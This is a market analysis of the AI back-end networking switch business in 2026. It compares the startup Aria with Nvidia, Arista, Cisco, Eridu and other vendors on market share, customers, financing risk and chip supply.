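In the second quarter of 2026, Celestica sold the most Ethernet switches for AI back-end networks, with Nvidia close behind, Arista third and Cisco fourth, according to Dell'Oro Group. Celestica builds equipment under contract for other companies, including large cloud companies that supply their own software. Celestica and Nvidia together had nearly half of the market in 2025.

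Dell'Oro says Arista would have been closer to the top two if its sales had included deferred revenue. Deferred revenue is money a company has billed but can't count as revenue yet, for example because the customer is still testing the equipment.

The companies' own results are harder to compare, because each reports a different category:

| Company | Latest figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
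| Nvidia, networking | $14.8 billion, quarter ended April 2026 | NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet |
| Arista, whole company | $3.66 billion, third quarter of 2026 | AI and other products, plus services |
| Cisco, networking segment | $11.13 billion, quarter ended October 2026 | Switches, routers, telecommunications and optical products |
| Cisco, AI infrastructure | $9 billion, forecast for fiscal 2027 | Sales to the largest cloud companies only |

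Nvidia's networking sales nearly tripled in a year and made up about a fifth of its data center revenue in the April quarter, according to the company's results. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, they were $31 billion, according to CRN's *Nvidia Hits Record Quarterly Growth, Says It's The 'World's Largest Networking Business'*. Aria can't compete for all of this revenue, because some of it comes from NVLink, which an Ethernet switch can't replace.

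Arista's revenue grew by 58.5 percent, its fastest growth since it went public, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Arista Networks Q3 2026* (2026). Arista also spent $486.9 million on research and development in the quarter. At that rate, it spends $125 million, the amount of Aria's announced funding, every 24 days.

Narcisi (2026) reported in November, in *Cisco CEO Sees 'Multi-Billion-Dollar Networking Super Cycle' As Agentic AI Demand Surges*, that Cisco's networking segment grew by 43 percent. Much of the segment has little to do with AI clusters, so the $9 billion forecast is more useful, although it leaves out neoclouds. Three months earlier, Cisco had forecast $7.5 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cisco Q4 2026* (2026). Cisco took $9.3 billion of AI orders in fiscal 2026 but had only about $4 billion of AI infrastructure revenue, so it began the new year with a large backlog.

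Cisco also gained more market share than any other company in both the first and second quarters of 2026, according to Dell'Oro. Buyers are willing to change suppliers, but in this case they moved to a company that has sold networks for decades.

### The advantages of an established vendor

Nvidia's main advantage over Aria is that it also sells the accelerators. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia is protected from competitors by the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips, and never was by the chips themselves. The call offered some support for this, as the largest cloud companies brought Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor needed.

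Spectrum-6, Nvidia's latest Ethernet switch, is part of the same platform. Nvidia also offers builders what it calls a complete playbook for designing, building and operating an AI data center (NVIDIA, 2026). Aria promises much the same help from its embedded engineers. But when a job runs slowly, the operator of an all-Nvidia cluster has one company to call, whereas with Aria's switches, the operator or Aria's engineers may first have to prove whose part is at fault.

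A company that sells both accelerators and switches can also discount them together. In the earlier example of a $100 million cluster, the servers cost $80 million and the network costs $12.5 million. If an accelerator maker took 2 percent off the servers for buyers that also chose its network, the buyer would save $1.6 million, and Aria would have to cut its own price by 13 percent to match that. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has made such an offer to any of Aria's prospective customers.

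Arista can't bundle accelerators, but it sells more kinds of network equipment than Aria does. In November 2026 it introduced a line of routers for inference spread over many sites. *Arista takes aim at the next AI network battleground* (Kerravala, 2026) gives three reasons to spread inference out: shorter delays for AI agents that make dozens of model calls in a row, laws that require data to stay in a country, and the need to use power and space wherever they are available. Traffic then travels between sites, so operators want routers with large buffers and encryption. An Arista executive quoted in the article says roughly 30 percent of the company's AI business already comes from scale-across networks.

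Aria's three switches are for use inside a data center. A neocloud with several sites could connect its accelerators with Aria's equipment and link its sites with Arista's routers, but it would then have two suppliers, two sets of management tools and two support contracts. Some operators prefer having a second supplier to bargain with, but a small company with few network engineers may find the arrangement a burden.

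### Competing telemetry and tuning

Aria's rivals also sell versions of the features it promotes most. Arista's AI Analyzer measures traffic in fine detail, and Nvidia, Juniper and Cisco sell switches that spread traffic automatically.

Any advantage Aria has must come from how it combines these functions with data from the jobs and help from its engineers. An established vendor could copy much of this, but it would also have to support many older products, while Aria has only three switches to support.

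Cisco's results help explain why Aria puts its software inside a switch instead of selling it separately. Cisco's observability products, which monitor customers' systems, brought in $279 million in the October quarter, up 2 percent. Its networking revenue was 40 times as large and grew much faster. This suggests AI buyers are spending on equipment, though the comparison is loose because the observability products cover far more than AI clusters.

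A software company can still make that approach less attractive by working with switches the customer already has. Aria would then need either to persuade the customer to replace working hardware or to wait until the customer builds its next cluster.

### The other startups

Nexthop, Upscale AI and Eridu build switches and complete systems, so they are Aria's closest rivals among the newer companies. All three, like Aria, are on CRN's 2026 list of the ten hottest networking startups. Nexthop overlaps most visibly with Aria because it also advertises a hardened version of SONiC.

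Xsight and Cornelis design chips for switches and network cards. They compete more directly with Broadcom and Nvidia than with Aria. Either could help Aria by becoming a second source of switch chips, though Aria would first have to rewrite its telemetry code.

DriveNets and Netris compete with Aria through software. A buyer can pair network software with switches from a large manufacturer and get some automation without depending on a startup's hardware. Hedgehog makes a similar offer with its SONiC-based software. DriveNets also began selling its own Tomahawk 6 switches in July 2026, so it is no longer only a software company.

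Eridu is the most useful company to compare with Aria because it has raised more money and chosen different first customers. The table's details about Eridu come from Narcisi's December article.

| | Aria | Eridu |
|---|---|---|
| Announced funding | $125 million | More than $200 million |
| Public launch | November 2025 | March 2026 |
| Stage | Switches on sale since April 2026 | Serving or seeking hyperscalers as its first customers |
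| Early customers | Neoclouds, AI systems integrators and managed infrastructure providers | Hyperscalers |
| Sales through partners | Already part of its business | Planned for neoclouds, service providers and large enterprises |
| Investors include | Sutter Hill, Atreides, Valor, Eclipse Ventures | Socratic Partners, John Doerr, Hudson River Trading, Eclipse Capital |

Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centers, such as the big public cloud providers and consumer internet companies. If Eridu succeeds with them, it plans to move on to the neoclouds that Aria is already trying to win as customers.

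The same investor may have backed both Aria and Eridu. Aria's press release names Eclipse Ventures, and Narcisi lists Eclipse Capital among Eridu's investors, but neither source confirms that they are the same firm. If they are, the firm probably sees Aria and Eridu as different kinds of business, because venture capital firms often avoid investing in direct competitors.

Startups that build networks for AI data centers attract much more money than most other networking startups. Highway 9, which sells private 5G networks and is on the same CRN list, raised $25 million in its first round in 2024. Dispersive Stealth Networking, which hides and encrypts traffic, has reported about $4.89 million in equity funding. Aria's $125 million is therefore large for a networking startup, but not for one that builds AI networks.

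### Why neoclouds come first

Nvidia's results show how fast demand outside the hyperscalers is growing. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ended October 2026. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of that, and AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises accounted for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue from the second group grew 195 percent in a year. Together with the total, that implies revenue from hyperscalers grew about 71 percent.

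The AI cloud group includes more than neoclouds, and it has already spent much of its money on Nvidia's own network products. Even so, new clusters on this scale give Aria many chances to bid. A neocloud building its first large cluster has no existing network to match and may have no team that knows how to tune RoCE. Aria's engineers can do that tuning, and Aria's support for accelerators from several makers suits a company that rents out whatever chips it can get.

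Hyperscalers need less of what Aria sells. Meta writes its own switch operating system and buys switches that use chips from two makers. Celestica leads Dell'Oro's ranking, which suggests that other large buyers also want a manufacturer more than a finished product. These customers might use Aria's telemetry code, but they would have little reason to pay for its version of SONiC or its embedded engineers.

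A hyperscaler's order could also be too large for Aria to finance. At Aria's implied price of $6,500 per accelerator, a network for 32,768 accelerators, the largest two-tier network at 400 gigabits, would cost about $213 million. On the assumption that parts make up 60 percent of that price, Aria would need $128 million to buy them, more than all the funding it has announced. A deposit from the customer or credit from a manufacturer would reduce that amount, but a startup can hardly count on either.

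On the same assumption, a network for 1,000 accelerators would tie up about $3.9 million. Aria could build several of these at once and still pay its engineers. A late payment or canceled order would also do less damage.

The largest neoclouds may be almost as hard for Aria to win as hyperscalers. CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first companies to run Vera Rubin racks, and both buy enough from Nvidia to get close attention from its engineers. Aria's most likely customers are smaller operators or the integrators that build clusters for them.

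### Why a buyer might hesitate

A network is a small part of a cluster's cost, but a failure in it can idle everything else. The 1,000 accelerators in Aria's website example earn about $173,000 a day. If Aria charged 10 percent less than a rival for the $6.5 million network, the buyer would save about $650,000, but less than four extra days of downtime over five years would cancel the saving. A cautious buyer may reasonably pay more for equipment whose faults other customers have already found.

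The buyer also needs the supplier to last. Switches stay in use for about five years, much longer than Aria has existed, and need spare parts, security fixes and round-the-clock support throughout. A startup can run out of money or, even if it does well, be bought by a larger company that drops the product. Juniper bought Karam's previous company, Apstra, so customers may well ask what would happen if he sold Aria.

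Aria's strongest answer to concerns about its survival is that other companies sell similar Tomahawk switches. If Aria shut down, its customers could buy those and keep most of their network, but they would lose Aria's telemetry and agents. They would also need someone to maintain Aria's version of SONiC on the switches they kept.

Aria also embeds engineers with its customers, which gives an early customer more attention than a large vendor would normally give a small account. But the more a customer relies on these engineers, the more it loses if they leave or if Aria becomes too busy to send them. Aria expects its partners to take over some of this work, which would help if those partners also kept spare parts and trained their own staff.

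Buyers can limit the risk. An operator could start with one cluster, keep spare switches on site, and require access to Aria's source code if the company closes. In a network with several planes, it could buy one plane from Aria and another from a rival. Losing Aria's plane would slow the cluster instead of stopping it, provided the network cards could move all their traffic to the other plane. The operator could also compare the two suppliers side by side, though it would have to run two sets of tools.

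Nvidia, the largest supplier, announced on November 12, 2026, that its co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive. Kerravala concluded that Nvidia could carry out its existing plans without him but had yet to show who would set its direction. Aria would find it much harder to replace Karam, because Nvidia has a published roadmap through 2028 and thousands of engineers to follow it.

### Money and chips in late 2026

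AI shares fell in autumn 2026, but the large vendors' orders did not. In November, Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70 percent to roughly 75 percent, and Cisco also raised its AI forecast. Share prices depend on what investors expect several years ahead, so they can fall while current sales are rising.

The fall matters to Aria mainly because it could make raising money more expensive. Investors often value a startup by comparing it with listed companies. If Aria needed another $100 million and investors valued it at $1 billion after the investment, it would have to sell a 10 percent stake. At $600 million, it would have to sell about 17 percent. Aria raised its money before the autumn, so it doesn't need more until its cash runs low. How soon that happens depends on its spending and on how much hardware it has to finance, neither of which is public.

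Its customers may be affected sooner. Neoclouds commonly borrow to buy accelerators and repay the loans from rent. When rental prices fall, as they did for Nvidia's B300 in November, neoclouds can borrow less against the same cluster. Long contracts protect those that already have them, but a company still looking for tenants may postpone its next cluster and the network order for it.

Nvidia is trying to make more credit available for AI infrastructure. In August it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion of outside capital over time, though the plan still depended on final agreements. Aria could benefit if some of that money reaches neoclouds, because the clusters they build with it will need networks. But lenders that work with Nvidia may prefer a complete Nvidia system, which they can value and resell more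 easily than a mixed one. Nvidia didn't specify in its announcement whether borrowers could choose another company's switches.

Supply is a more immediate constraint than demand. In its report on the second quarter, Dell'Oro expected shortages to limit the back-end switch market for at least another one to two years. Nvidia has prepared by raising its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. That total covers all of Nvidia's products, but no startup can reserve factory capacity on a similar scale.

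Nvidia and Cisco also design their own switch chips, whereas Aria has to buy its Tomahawk chips from Broadcom and compete for them with much larger customers such as Arista. When chips are scarce, a supplier has good reason to serve its biggest customers first. Broadcom endorsed Aria's launch, but neither company has announced a guaranteed supply of chips.

Shortages could also bring Aria business. A neocloud that has accelerators waiting in a warehouse may accept an unfamiliar brand if its usual vendor can't deliver for months. As in the earlier example, opening six weeks sooner can be worth more than the price of the network. Aria can win these orders only if it has stock or a firm delivery date, and building stock uses cash it also needs for engineers.

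The move to faster switches gives Aria another opening, because buyers have to test new equipment anyway. Switches with 800-gigabit ports still made up the vast majority of back-end shipments in the second quarter of 2026, while customers had received 1.6-terabit models only as samples. Dell'Oro expects the change in speed to shift market share. But Aria's head start with Tomahawk 6 may be short. Celestica planned to start producing 1.6-terabit switches in the second half of the year, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*, and Arista already lists switches with the same port counts as Aria's.
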